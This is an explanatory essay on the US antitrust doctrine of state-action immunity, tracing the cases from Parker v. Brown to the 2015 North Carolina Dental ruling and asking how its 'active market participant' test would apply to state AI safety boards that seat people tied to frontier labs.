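# The North Carolina Dental ruling and state AI boards that seat industry members

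## When federal antitrust law applies to state bodies

American states regulate many trades through boards, and people who work in the trade often sit on them. For example, dentists sit on dental boards and lawyers grade bar exams. Federal antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses, does not apply to a state's own decision to restrict competition. This exemption is called state-action immunity. In 2015, in a case about North Carolina's dental board, the US Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates has this immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The rule developed from older cases about raisins, wine, sewage and lawyers' fees. It would also govern a state board that writes safety rules for artificial intelligence and gives seats to employees or allies of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose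 AI models.

### What Section 1 forbids

Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890. The current text of Section 1, in FindLaw's *15 U.S.C. § 1*, makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce among the several States." A violation is a felony. A corporation faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. Harmed private parties can also sue for three times their damages.

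A Section 1 violation requires an agreement, so a company that decides by itself to hold back a product does not commit one. Businesses also do not form an agreement just by obeying the same government command. In a 1986 case about rent control in Berkeley, California, the U.S. Supreme Court held that landlords do not conspire merely because they all comply with the same ordinance. But if three rival frontier labs promise one another not to release a model until it passes a certain safety test, they have made a contract about what each will sell and when. Section 1 covers that kind of arrangement, whatever the reason for it.

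In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument that a public-spirited purpose takes an agreement outside the statute. A couple buying a house in Fairfax County, Virginia, needed a title examination, which only a lawyer could perform. The first lawyer they asked quoted exactly the minimum fee in a schedule published by the county bar association, 1 percent of the property's value. They wrote to 36 others, and none of the 19 who replied would charge less. The county bar argued that the practice of law is not "trade or commerce" because it is a learned profession whose goal is service to the community. The Court refused to read an exception for learned professions into Section 1. Because the schedule fixed fees, the couple did not have to prove that it had raised them.

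Two qualifications in the opinion matter for safety rules. The justices said that a purely advisory schedule would have presented a different question, and that this one was a rigid price floor partly because the threat of professional discipline backed it. In a footnote, they also allowed that the public-service side of a profession might call for treating some practices differently. So an agreement covered by Section 1 is not automatically illegal. Courts judge many agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the competitive benefits, and a sensible safety pact might survive. State-action immunity is valuable because it spares a defendant that weighing.

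### Parker and the raisin growers

The immunity comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Parker v. Brown* (1943). One zone in California produced almost all the raisins eaten in the United States and nearly half the world crop. Under a state program for the 1940 crop, growers had to put half their raisins in a "stabilization pool" and at least another fifth in a "surplus pool," and could sell the remaining 30 percent through ordinary channels. When the program took effect, the price to growers rose at once from $45 a ton to $55 or more. Brown, a grower and packer with contracts to fill, sued to stop the program.

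The Court was willing to assume that the growers would have violated the Sherman Act if they had arranged this among themselves as a cartel, and that Congress could have forbidden a state to run such a program. But Chief Justice Stone found nothing in the text to suggest that Congress had done so, since the Act applies to "persons" and never mentions states as its targets. The legislative history supported the same reading, because the bill's sponsor had said that it prevented only "business combinations." Both points were reinforced by a presumption about federalism. The states are sovereign except where the Constitution lets Congress subtract from their authority, so an unstated purpose to nullify a state's control over its own officers "is not lightly to be attributed to Congress."

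Industry had a large part in the raisin program. Ten growers could petition for a plan. A state official chose the committee that drafted it from the growers' own nominees, and the plan took effect only if 65 percent of growers, owning 51 percent of the acreage, consented. The Court considered it the state's program because a state commission reviewed the draft before the growers gave their consent. The governor appointed eight of the commission's nine members. The commission held a public hearing, had to find that the draft served the purposes of the statute, and could change it. The state then enforced the plan with criminal penalties.

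Stone also wrote that a state cannot make private parties immune just by authorizing them to break the Sherman Act or by declaring their conduct legal. Most of the later law is an attempt to distinguish that situation from the raisin program.

The immunity may not be good policy. The law professor Alexander Volokh points out that a cartel backed by statute may be worse for consumers than a private one. Private cartels tend to break down when members cheat or new sellers arrive, whereas a state can punish cheating and keep the cartel going until the legislature repeals the statute. This is a fair criticism of the immunity's effects, but it doesn't refute the legal reasoning, which was about what Congress meant in 1890 rather than what helps consumers.

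Because *Parker* rests on a reading of a statute, Congress could undo it. For the same reason, the U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission argue in their *En Banc Brief for the United States and the Federal Trade Commission* (2021), filed in a case about Georgia's dental board, that "immunity" is the wrong word. In their view, the Sherman Act does not prohibit what the state does, so a defendant has a defense to liability, not a right to avoid being sued. The label affects whether a board that loses its *Parker* argument early in a case can appeal at once or must first go through a trial.

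### The two Midcal requirements

Private businesses that claim the state's protection must meet both requirements of the test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980). The restraint must be "one clearly articulated and affirmatively expressed as state policy" (clear articulation), and the policy must be "actively supervised" by the state itself (active supervision).

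California required wine producers and wholesalers to file price schedules or contracts with the state, and barred wholesalers from selling to retailers at any other price. Midcal, a wholesaler, sold 27 cases of Gallo wine below Gallo's posted price, admitted doing so, and challenged the scheme. The scheme easily met the first requirement because the statute expressly permitted producers to control resale prices. It failed the second because California did not set the prices, review whether they were reasonable, regulate the contract terms, or monitor the market. The state only punished wholesalers who departed from prices that private firms had set. The U.S. Supreme Court called this a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price fixing.

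The justices noted that a state that took over liquor sales completely would have been immune, even though that restricts competition far more. Immunity depends on who made the decision, not on how much competition the state removes.

### Cities, and how clear is clear

Cities have to meet only the first requirement, under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Town of Hallie v. City of Eau Claire* (1985). Eau Claire, Wisconsin, owned the only sewage treatment plant available to four neighboring towns. It refused to treat the towns' sewage, but would serve landowners there if they voted to join the city and also used its sewage collection service. The towns, which wanted to compete in collecting sewage, said the city was abusing its monopoly.

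They argued first that Wisconsin had never clearly articulated a policy against competition, because its statutes did not mention competition. The Court thought this view of how legislatures work was unrealistic. State law let cities decide which areas to serve and refuse service outside their boundaries, and anticompetitive conduct was "a foreseeable result" of that power. A statute therefore does not have to mention competition, but it does have to address the market in question. Three years earlier the Court had refused immunity to Boulder, Colorado, which relied on a state constitutional provision giving cities general authority over local affairs. The Court found that provision insufficient because it was neutral about cable television, the market at issue.

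The Court later narrowed the foreseeability test in *FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System* (2013). It held that Georgia had not endorsed anticompetitive hospital mergers merely by giving local hospital authorities a general power to acquire hospitals.

The towns also argued that the state was not supervising Eau Claire. The U.S. Supreme Court described supervision as one form of evidence that whoever restrains competition is carrying out the state's policy and not their own. That evidence is necessary for a private party, which may be presumed to act mainly for itself, but a city may be presumed to act in the public interest unless someone shows otherwise. Its officials face elections, its conduct is more exposed to scrutiny than a company's, and there is "little or no danger" that it is taking part in a private price-fixing arrangement. The remaining risk is that a city will put local interests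 ahead of the state's, and the Court thought clear articulation was enough to address it.

### When a bar committee's act is the court's own

The state itself does not have to show clear articulation or active supervision. When a legislature passes a statute, or a state supreme court makes rules for the legal profession, the action is the state's own, so no evidence is needed to connect it to the state. The U.S. Supreme Court said this expressly in *Hoover v. Ronwin* (1984), on the condition that the state court is acting "legislatively rather than judicially." The Court left open whether a governor has the same standing, and the U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission took no position on that question in 2021.

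It is harder to tell whether federal antitrust law applies when a sovereign body delegates its work. A state supreme court, for example, has lawyers grade bar exams and investigate other lawyers' advertisements. Three cases about bar bodies show when the lawyers' work counts as the court's own.

In *Goldfarb* it did not. The Virginia State Bar was a state agency by law, and it had given the county's fee schedule its force by issuing ethics opinions under which a lawyer who habitually charged less was presumptively guilty of misconduct. But no Virginia statute mentioned fees. The state supreme court's rules let lawyers consider fee schedules and told them not "to be controlled" by them, and nothing showed that the court had approved the ethics opinions. Being a state agency "for some limited purposes," the justices wrote, did not let the bar foster anticompetitive practices for the benefit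 of its members. (They also said that the state must compel the conduct. The Court dropped that demand for cities in *Town of Hallie*, and for private parties in a companion case the same day.)

Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the bar on this point in *Bates v. State Bar of Arizona* (1977). Arizona had suspended two lawyers for advertising. The profession's national association had written the ban, but the Arizona Supreme Court had adopted it as its own rule and made the final decisions on enforcement. The state bar acted as that court's agent, under its continuous supervision, so the lawyers' antitrust claim failed. State-action immunity applies only to antitrust law, however, and the lawyers defeated the ban under the First Amendment.

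*Hoover* went further. Ronwin failed the Arizona bar exam in 1974 and alleged that the examiners, themselves practicing lawyers, had set the passing score to admit only as many new competitors as they wanted. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected his suit by four votes to three. Arizona's high court had appointed the committee of examiners and specified the exam subjects. Its rules required the examiners to file their grading formula with the court thirty days before the exam and allowed unsuccessful candidates to petition the court. Most importantly, the committee could only make recommendations, and the court alone decided whom to admit. Ronwin objected that the Arizona judges did not know the formula was meant to limit admissions. The majority replied that this did not matter, because a sovereign's own act is immune whether or not its subordinates told it everything.

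Justice Stevens began his dissent with a baker whom London punished in 1316 for selling underweight loaves baked outside the city. The guild rules behind the punishment protected customers from bad bread and local bakers from competition, and modern licensing can do either or both. Stevens argued that when a state gives licensing power to people with a stake in the market, they may use public authority for private benefit. If Ronwin's allegation was true, his future competitors had decided to limit the number of competent lawyers, a decision nobody in Arizona's government had ever made.

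That is a strong objection, and the majority's answer to it is mostly formal. But *Hoover* is a narrow decision, as the majority stressed when it said it knew of no other trade or profession in which the sovereign directly decides who gets a license. An industry committee can share the state's immunity in this way only if the legislature or the high court keeps the final decision and actually makes it. Most boards instead issue their own rules and licenses, and the legislature that created them may not look at the subject again for years.

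In a footnote to *Town of Hallie*, the Court said it was "likely" that state agencies, like cities, would not need active supervision, but it did not decide the question. The comparison with cities works well enough for an agency of salaried officials but much less well for a board of practicing dentists, who answer to no general electorate and earn their living in the market they regulate. Such a board is part of the state by statute, as the Virginia State Bar was, but under the reasoning in *Midcal* and *Town of Hallie* its members look more like the wine producers.

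## The 2015 dental board ruling and its reasoning

*Town of Hallie* left open whether a state agency needs supervision. Thirty years later, in a dispute about teeth whitening, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) that a state board does need supervision when "a controlling number" of its decision-makers are active market participants. Active market participants are people who do business in the market the board regulates. The vote was six to three, with Justice Anthony Kennedy writing for the majority and Justice Samuel Alito for the dissenters.

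### The board and the teeth whiteners

North Carolina's Dental Practice Act made the State Board of Dental Examiners the state's agency for regulating dentistry. Six of its eight members had to be licensed dentists in active practice. The state's other licensed dentists chose them in elections that the board ran. Dental hygienists elected a hygienist to the seventh seat, and the governor appointed a consumer to the eighth. Members served three-year terms, with no more than two in a row. The Act gave no public official a way to remove an elected member, so in practice the board's dentists answered almost entirely to other dentists.

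In other respects the board looked like an ordinary agency. Its members swore an oath of office. It had to hold open meetings and keep public records, and its rules needed approval from a Rules Review Commission, whose members the legislature appointed. It had broad authority over dentists but very little over people without a license. If it thought someone was practicing dentistry unlawfully, it could ask a court for an injunction, as any resident of the state could.

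Dentists in North Carolina started whitening teeth in the 1990s, and eight of the ten people who served on the board in the relevant period earned substantial fees from whitening. By 2003 non-dentists were offering the service for less. Dentists complained to the board, but few warned of harm to customers, and most were chiefly concerned about the low prices. The board put a dentist in charge of an investigation, and its hygienist and consumer member did not take part. The board's chief operations officer said that it was "going forth to do battle" with the non-dentists.

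Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 cease-and-desist letters, on official letterhead, to teeth-whitening businesses and the manufacturers that supplied them. Many of the letters told the recipient to stop practicing dentistry, warned that practicing without a license is a crime, and stated or strongly implied that whitening teeth counts as dentistry. In early 2007 the board persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn cosmetologists against offering the service. Later that year it wrote to mall operators, suggesting that they consider expelling the whitening kiosks. After these efforts, non-dentists stopped offering teeth whitening in North Carolina.

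The legislature had never decided that teeth whitening is dentistry, and the practice did not exist when it passed the Act. The board could have proposed a rule to the Rules Review Commission or asked a judge for an injunction, and either step would have involved someone from outside the profession. Instead it sent letters, which needed nobody's approval. As Kennedy pointed out, state officials may not have known that the board had decided the question.

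### The FTC's case

In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, charged the board with an unfair method of competition. It brought the case under the Federal Trade Commission Act, where state-action immunity works the same way as under the Sherman Act. The board asked for dismissal, claiming immunity. An administrative law judge at the agency refused, and the FTC's commissioners upheld the refusal. They called the board a "public/private hybrid" that needed active supervision and did not have it.

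After a hearing on the merits, the judge found that the board had unreasonably restrained trade. The board defended its letters as a public safety measure, but the commissioners rejected that defense because considerable evidence suggested that whitening by non-dentists is a safe cosmetic procedure. They ordered the board to stop telling people that non-dentists may not whiten teeth, and to write again to everyone who had received a letter, explaining the limits of the board's authority and the recipients' right to seek a ruling from a state court. Nobody in the case asked for money damages. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers North Carolina, affirmed the FTC's decision in full in 2013.

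By the time the U.S. Supreme Court heard argument in October 2014, the dispute had narrowed to the board's argument that a state agency does not need supervision. Both sides assumed that North Carolina had clearly articulated a policy of displacing competition in dentistry, which is one half of the *Midcal* test. The board did not claim that anyone had supervised its campaign against the whiteners.

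### The majority's argument

Kennedy began by explaining that state-action immunity is "disfavored" because courts are generally reluctant to find unwritten exceptions to a statute. The immunity covers restrictions on competition that the state has actually chosen and for which it accepts political responsibility. A state may decide to abolish competition in a market, but Kennedy denied that this includes the lesser power to let sellers control the market without supervision.

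The majority reasoned that a profession's ethical standards may blend with private motives "in a way difficult even for market participants to discern." A dentist on the board might sincerely believe that teeth whitening by non-dentists is dangerous, also be losing income to them, and be unable to say which of these decided the vote. This claim is more modest than an accusation of greed and harder to rebut. The majority was assessing a "structural risk" that board members would confuse their own interests with the state's goals, and it said expressly that it was not questioning anyone's good faith.

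If employees of frontier labs held a controlling number of seats on a state AI board, the board would therefore need supervision, even if every one of them had joined out of real concern about safety.

In a 1991 case about billboards in Columbia, South Carolina, the Court had already refused to make immunity depend on whether officials had in fact acted selfishly. A newcomer to the business claimed that the city had conspired with an established local company when it restricted new billboards. The justices let the city keep its immunity, reasoning that nearly all regulation helps some people and hurts others, and that judges should not probe officials' motives. Kennedy concluded that if courts cannot take away a body's immunity afterwards because of bad motives, they have to be careful about which bodies get it in the first place, and they can judge that only from a body's structure and incentives.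 This is probably the best step in the opinion, because it explains why the majority focused on who sat on the board rather than on what they were thinking.

Clear articulation cannot remove the risk, because a legislature can state a policy in general terms and leave the important questions open. North Carolina had banned the unlicensed practice of dentistry, but the board's dentists decided whether that ban covered teeth-whitening kiosks in shopping malls. Active supervision lets a state official check such decisions.

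The board's main argument was that the statute called it a state agency. Kennedy replied that the need for supervision depends on the risk of self-dealing, not on what a state calls its regulators. In *Goldfarb*, the Court had denied immunity to the Virginia State Bar, which was also a state agency.

The footnote about agencies in *Town of Hallie* was more awkward for the majority. Kennedy read it as a remark about ordinary agencies, which resemble cities. A city has elected officials and no private prices to protect, and it regulates so many parts of the economy that no single trade is likely to run it. A board of practicing dentists ordinarily has none of these features. It more closely resembles a private trade association to which the state has given regulatory power, and such an association has to be supervised. The board needs supervision even if its members are sworn in and its meetings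 are public, because practicing dentists still make the decisions.

The majority said little about what supervision requires because North Carolina had provided none. At a minimum, someone with no stake in the market must review the substance of a decision and be able to veto or change it. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission have since read the ruling to mean that the board bears the burden of proving both *Midcal* requirements.

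### Alito's dissent and the majority's replies

Alito, joined by Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, thought the case was simple because the Sherman Act does not apply to state agencies and the dental board was a state agency.

Justice Alito, who dissented, had good evidence that the board was a state agency. The legislature had created it, fixed its membership, defined the practice of dentistry and set the licensing standards. The board had to report annually to the secretary of state, the attorney general and a legislative committee, and state law automatically suspended the board if it failed to file the report. Alito said that *Midcal* was about a private trade association, and that its test identifies when private conduct can count as the state's, a question that does not arise when the state itself is acting.

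Kennedy repeated the answer he had given the board, that a label does not settle who is really deciding. The two opinions rest on different ideas of what a state is. For Alito, a body belongs to the state if the legislature created it and gave it public power. Kennedy also asked whether anyone accountable to the public had made the particular decision, and in this case nobody had.

Alito also relied on history. States had set up medical and dental boards before the Sherman Act passed in 1890, and had often staffed them with practitioners. In 1889, the Supreme Court upheld a West Virginia law that required every physician to get a certificate from the state board of health. It is hard to believe that members of Congress thought they were putting such boards at risk. The majority did not really respond to this, and relied on the Court's precedents since 1943. Still, Alito's history supports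 him less than it first appears to. By his own account, the Sherman Act did not threaten state licensing in 1890 because people then understood Congress's power over commerce to be much narrower. If so, Congress had no reason to decide whether to spare the boards.

Alito's other historical example was the raisin program in *Parker*, in which the growers played a large part. He wrote that the case would certainly have come out the other way if the justices had looked for industry control in 1943. The majority did not discuss the growers' role, but a fairly good reply is that the state commission could change the draft plan, which is close to the kind of review the majority wanted from North Carolina.

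Alito also found it puzzling that a sovereign state's board should get less favorable treatment than a city, which is not sovereign. The majority's reasoning explains the difference, because the Court had excused cities from supervision based on their incentives, and the dentists had different incentives.

Justice Alito's practical objections have held up better. He asked whether a "controlling number" means a majority and, if so, why the Court did not say so. If it can mean less, a minority that votes as a bloc might control a board, as might a chair who sets the agenda and can veto rules. He also asked whether a dentist who stops practicing for one term, but plans to return, is still active in the market, and whether the result would have been different if most members had been dentists who did not whiten teeth. The majority answered none of these questions. It did not have to, because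 practicing dentists held six of the board's eight seats, but a state designing a new board has to guess the answers.

Alito's deeper complaint was about regulatory capture, the process by which an industry comes to control its regulator. He said that capture happens in many ways and that critics had accused the FTC itself of it, so he questioned why the majority asked only whether board members are active in the market. He suspected that the majority had chosen this "rather crude test" because real capture is so hard to detect, and he thought courts should leave the subject alone for that reason. The majority did not reply directly, but an answer can be inferred from the rest of its opinion. The rule covers one arrangement in which the conflict of interest is plain from the statute, and it requires review by someone else, so it can be applied without detecting capture. A crude test also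 has the advantage that a legislature can apply it in advance, though the vagueness of "controlling number" reduces that advantage.

Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, and Justice Alito, in dissent, both accepted that a state may have good reasons to put experts on its boards. Alito worried that states would now change who sits on their boards and lose practitioners' knowledge. He noted that a dental board staffed by accountants would favor dentists less but would know little about dentistry. Kennedy addressed North Carolina's argument that the threat of lawsuits would discourage dedicated professionals from serving. He wrote that there would be "some cause for concern" if that were true, and he praised a tradition of professional self-government that he traced back to the Hippocratic Oath.

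But he thought states could deal with the problem. The board was worried mainly about money damages, which were not at issue, and the Court left open whether board members might be immune from them. A state can pay for its members' defense and any judgment against them. It can also restore the board's antitrust immunity by adopting a clear policy and supervising the board. If antitrust law is still a bad fit for the professions, only Congress can change that. The Court had said the same in 1988 to doctors who warned that antitrust liability would stop physicians from reviewing one another's work.

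These replies are sensible, but a state that can protect its experts may not do so. Until its legislature acts, a volunteer on an unsupervised board carries some risk that a salaried official in an ordinary agency doesn't.

### Who sits on licensing boards

Kennedy's premise about market participants is a claim about how people behave, and one dental board in North Carolina cannot establish it. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, an antitrust professor at Vanderbilt University, has done much of the relevant research, but she took the FTC's side in the case in *Brief of Antitrust Scholars as Amici Curiae in Support of Respondent* (Allensworth, Elhauge and Edlin, 2015). Kennedy also cited an earlier article that she had written with Edlin. Her counts of board seats, at least, come from statutes that anyone can check.

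Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, searched the statutes of all fifty states and cross-checked them against official websites to list every state occupational licensing board. She counted an occupation as licensed if the law requires people to meet education, experience or examination requirements before doing the work. This left out voluntary certification, simple registration and business licenses. She also excluded state bar associations because statutes do not create them. She found 1,790 boards, about 78 percent of which had express power to make rules.

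She called a board "dominated" if the law required most of its members to hold a license that the board itself issues. Under this definition, 1,515 boards, or 85 percent, were dominated. Some of these reached a majority only by combining different kinds of license holder, such as four veterinarians and a veterinary technician on a board of eight. Excluding those boards leaves 1,239, or 69 percent. In Michigan and Tennessee, every board was dominated. California, at 47 percent, was the only state below half.

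These figures probably understate professional control. Allensworth did not count a physician on an acupuncture board, for instance, because the board does not license physicians. She also counted only the legal minimum where a statute set one. Hawaii's law required "at least four" licensed brokers on its nine-member real estate commission, which actually had seven.

Allensworth then read hundreds of sets of minutes from more than 80 boards, about 5 percent of the total. Seats were often vacant, and a disproportionate share of the vacant seats were for members of the public. Connecticut had left a public seat on its board for shorthand reporters unfilled for five years, which gave the reporters a majority at most meetings. On New Jersey's court reporting board, professionals had been in the majority for every decision since 2014. Several times, only two members attended, both professionals,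 and they made decisions for a board that was supposed to have six members. On South Carolina's dental board, the public member could not vote on licensing examinations. The minutes do not establish how common such cases are, because the sample was not random and many boards do not post minutes.

North Carolina's dental board was therefore quite ordinary. But Alito could accept all these numbers and say they only confirm how states have always staffed their boards. The statutes only establish who has the power to decide, so they are not evidence of how board members use it.

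### How boards decide

Allensworth spent four years studying Tennessee's licensing system. She attended many board meetings and interviewed more than 180 people across 28 professions, according to the podcast Freakonomics Radio, which interviewed her. She published the research in 2025 as a book, *The Licensing Racket*.

Allensworth's most striking number is that Tennessee's board for alarm system contractors was ten times more likely to act on a complaint about unlicensed work than on one about quality or safety, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Licensing Racket* (2025), a review of her book. Most complaints came from customers, about matters such as bad installation, high-pressure selling and exploitation of the elderly, and the board dismissed most of them. In a podcast interview with the Institute for Justice (2025), a law firm that often sues licensing boards, Allensworth described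 one of the board's cases about unlicensed work. A handyman had installed a store-bought camera system for a neighbor and then advertised the service on his business card. The board's staff asked for leniency because he had not known that he needed a license and had promised to stop. The board imposed the maximum fine, and he had to pay $1,000.

She did not find the cartel she had expected, with its "mustache-twirling villain." The board members struck her as people of high integrity. They told her that they put the profession's interests aside when they acted as regulators, but she rarely saw them do so. When the staff of the board for alcohol and drug abuse counselors proposed loosening the entry requirements slightly, members worried aloud about counselors' pay. Tennessee had about 400 of these counselors at the time, and 70,000 people with opioid use disorder.

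This is close to what Kennedy described. The board members knew they had a conflict of interest and believed they had dealt with it. The boards' salaried staff, whose pay did not depend on the profession's income, saw the problem much more clearly.

Her findings about discipline fit the antitrust theory less well, because a cartel acting only to raise its members' incomes would have reason to expel some competitors. Boards that were severe with outsiders were lenient with their own licensees. In cases where it had evidence of sexual misconduct, Tennessee's medical board let two-thirds of the doctors keep their licenses, according to the Cato Institute's review of the book.

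Allensworth argues that board members identify with the professionals they judge. At the first hearing she attended, a doctor who had traded drugs for sex with 11 patients got his license back. Nobody on the board knew him or stood to gain from the decision. That is partly why she resists the word "corruption" in her Freakonomics Radio interview. Most of the members were physicians, and they saw someone who had started out much as they had and then lost his way. So the risk of seating members of a profession on its own board seems real, but it is broader than the financial motive that concerns antitrust law.

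Most of this evidence comes from a single state. It covers boards of practitioners and doesn't show how other regulators would have performed. One of the few comparisons is from Tennessee, where a government department with no industry board licenses burial services, while a board of funeral directors regulates funeral services. Allensworth told the Institute for Justice that the funeral board's rules were much more onerous. The difference is suggestive, but it comes from only one pair of related trades.

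In *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, Allensworth and Gallagher (2025) compared disciplinary outcomes in one American state with those in the United Kingdom, using two datasets they coded by hand. They found that the British outcomes were harsher, and argued that those outcomes were more appropriate. The British system gives people from outside the profession a larger role, but it also demands more legal expertise and gives decision-makers more guidance, so a comparison of the two whole systems cannot separate the effects of these differences.

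However, in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, Law and Hansen compared American medical boards between 1993 and 2003 and found that boards organizationally independent of state government disciplined doctors more often, as did larger boards and those with more staff. This does not refute Kennedy, because Law and Hansen measured how often boards punish insiders, not how they treat competitors, and because a board can be independent of the state without being controlled by practitioners. But it does suggest that closer ties to state government will not improve everything a board does.

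The ruling has had some effect on boards. Allensworth told the Institute for Justice that she had seen a board about to act when its lawyer stopped it by citing the North Carolina case. Board members disliked the decision enough to call it "the case that shall not be named." In her 2017 article, Allensworth counted more than a dozen antitrust suits against licensing boards since the ruling.

Yet Allensworth thinks very little of the bad regulation she saw would lose in an antitrust suit. Some of the most restrictive rules did not come from the boards. Tennessee's legislature raised the supervised practice required of alcohol and drug abuse counselors from 1,500 hours to 3,000 and then to 6,000, about three years of full-time work. Allensworth believes the counselors' board was behind both increases. If she is right, this is one of the other forms of capture Alito had in mind, and the 2015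 rule does not cover it, because a legislature's own acts are immune from antitrust law regardless of who lobbied for them.

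## Who is an active market participant, and when do they control a board?

A board needs supervision only if enough of its members are active market participants to control it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's dental board ruling, Justice Kennedy did not define either active market participation or control. He wrote of participants "in the occupation the board regulates," and six practicing dentists on a board of eight would satisfy any definition. The members of an AI board would be harder to classify, because the people who build AI models do not belong to a licensed occupation. The state would be regulating companies, and a member's connection to one of them might be a salary, shares, a research grant or just a similar outlook.

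### What the courts have settled

In the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court oral argument, the dental board's lawyer described its members as part-time officials who were market participants only "in their personal capacities." The Court gave that distinction no weight, so an AI lab employee who takes an oath of office to serve on a state AI board is still a market participant.

A state probably can't protect a board by having the governor appoint its members. According to the Federalist Society's summary of the case, the Fourth Circuit had ruled on agencies run by market participants elected by their peers, but Kennedy's statement of the holding does not mention elections. A state could still point out that other dentists had elected the dentists on North Carolina's board.

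Later dental cases have done little to clarify when market participants control a board, because the boards were as lopsided as North Carolina's. The board in the federal case *DDS v. Bd. of Dental Examiners of Ala* (Judge Proctor, 2019) had six dentists and one hygienist, all of whom the profession selects. In Georgia, a company alleged that practitioners held ten of eleven seats, according to the brief by the U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission.

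A closer case arose in St. Louis, where Uber and other plaintiffs sued the commission that regulates taxis. The complaint, quoted in Fortune (2015), alleged that the traditional taxi industry controlled the commission "by law." Miller wrote in *Taxicab Commission Goes Rogue, Blocks Free Uber Rides on July 4th*, an article for a Missouri think tank, that half of the commissioners represented existing taxi businesses. In *Wallen et al v. St. Louis Metropolitan Taxicab Commission et al* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri refused immunity because Missouri law did not clearly articulate a policy against competition, so it did not need to decide whether half the seats amount to control.

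Some legislatures have written their own definitions. Under the Louisiana Revised Statutes' *§37:43. Definitions* (2022), an active market participant is any individual or entity that holds a license from an occupational board, provides a service the board regulates, or is subject to the board's jurisdiction. Mississippi's definition, which FindLaw reproduces, is nearly the same but covers only individuals. Neither would fit an AI board well, because the lab would be subject to the board's jurisdiction but the lab employee sitting on the board would not be, at least not personally. Alabama requires a legislative office to review the rules of any professional board with "a controlling number" of active market participants, according to NCBarBlog's *DB II*. These statutes determine which boards a state will review, but they can't settle the federal question of what the Sherman Act means.

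### Board members with ties to a lab

Allensworth argues that active market participants are the people most likely to put their own interests first. On a licensing board, she would identify them with the license test from her survey. She would exclude consumers, even though they take part in the market, because they want low prices and good service. Counting them would also be absurd, since nearly everyone goes to a dentist and no dental board could be free of participants.

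The license test does not apply to AI, but the reasoning behind it does. A practicing dentist does business in the market and gains when competitors leave it. Some people connected with an AI lab meet only one of these conditions, which makes them hard to classify.

A current lab employee has both. A lawyer could object that the lab sells the model while the employee only draws a salary. The St. Louis decision gives this objection a little support. The judge dismissed the claims against the taxi companies whose owners and managers sat on the commission, because the complaint had not alleged that these commissioners were acting for their companies. But that ruling was about whether the companies were liable for what the commissioners did, not about whether the commissioners were market participants. A company can only do business through people, and its employees depend on it for their pay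 and may own its shares. A court that counts a dentist as a market participant is unlikely to exempt a lab's chief executive.

An employee on leave probably counts as an active market participant too. California's attorney general and her deputy noted in a formal opinion (Harris and Lee, 2015, *Opinion No. 15-402*) that the Court left open whether members who withdraw from practice during their term count, although the issue came up at oral argument. Allensworth would count a professional who suspends a license and can easily get it back, because that person only postpones the gains from weaker competition. A lab employee on leave who keeps her shares may not even have to postpone them, because her wealth grows during her term whenever the lab does well.

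A former employee with unsold equity is harder to classify. Allensworth would not count retired professionals as active market participants because they have permanently given up their financial interest, but that reason doesn't apply to a former employee who still holds equity. A retired dentist normally owns no part of the practices that are still open, whereas someone who left a lab last year may have most of her savings in it. However, Kennedy wrote "active," which would be redundant if owning an asset were enough. A large holding should probably count, given his concern with the structural risk of mixed motives, though a state could reasonably argue otherwise. The state can avoid the problem by requiring members to sell their equity before they take office, although shares in a private company may be difficult to sell.

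Some investors should also count as active market participants. A venture capitalist who sits on a lab's board of directors should count because she helps run the business. Someone whose pension fund has a small stake in a technology company should not, for much the same reason that dental patients don't. No court seems to have set a threshold between the two. An investor in several labs may be a greater concern than an employee of one, because she gains when all of them face less competition, including from each other.

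An academic whose research is funded by an AI lab sells nothing in the market and probably isn't a participant. Allensworth would also exclude professionals from neighboring fields, such as a physician on a board of chiropractors, partly because the chiropractors have no chance to trade favors with the physician. That reason is weaker for the academic, because the lab can renew a grant or let it lapse. But depending on a lab for funding doesn't by itself make the academic a market participant. An academic who regularly received consulting fees from the lab would be closer to an employee.

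The officer of a lab-funded nonprofit is in a similar position unless the labs set up the nonprofit to represent them. In that case the officer works for a trade association, which is what Kennedy compared the dental board to, and a court would have good reason to treat the officer as the labs' agent. It would have much less reason to do so if the officer worked for an independent charity with one lab among many donors.

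An ally who shares a lab's views but has no financial tie to it is clearly not a participant. To hold otherwise, a court would have to examine people's opinions, and the justices refused to probe officials' motives in the South Carolina billboard case. This is probably true even if the labs picked the ally. In *Choosing the Gatekeepers*, a study for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, Slivinski counted 96 instances in 23 states in which private associations choose the pool of candidates for a licensing board. A member who wants a second term then has a reason to please the association. But if a governor filled an AI board from a list drawn up by the labs, the 2015 rule would probably not apply as long as the nominees had no money at stake.

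### Which market counts

An auditor charges labs to test their models for safety. Whether the auditor is a participant depends on which market the board regulates. Justice Alito asked in his dissent whether the relevant market is the one a particular rule affects or everything within the agency's jurisdiction. Justice Kennedy's wording in the majority opinion favors the whole jurisdiction. He referred to the occupation the board regulates, dentistry, and treated all the dentists as participants while noting that only some offered whitening.

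Allensworth also prefers a test based on the board's whole jurisdiction, for practical reasons. Under a rule-by-rule test, a court would have to find out which services each member sells, and perhaps which ones they plan to sell. It would also have to define a market for every challenged rule, which antitrust lawyers find notoriously difficult.

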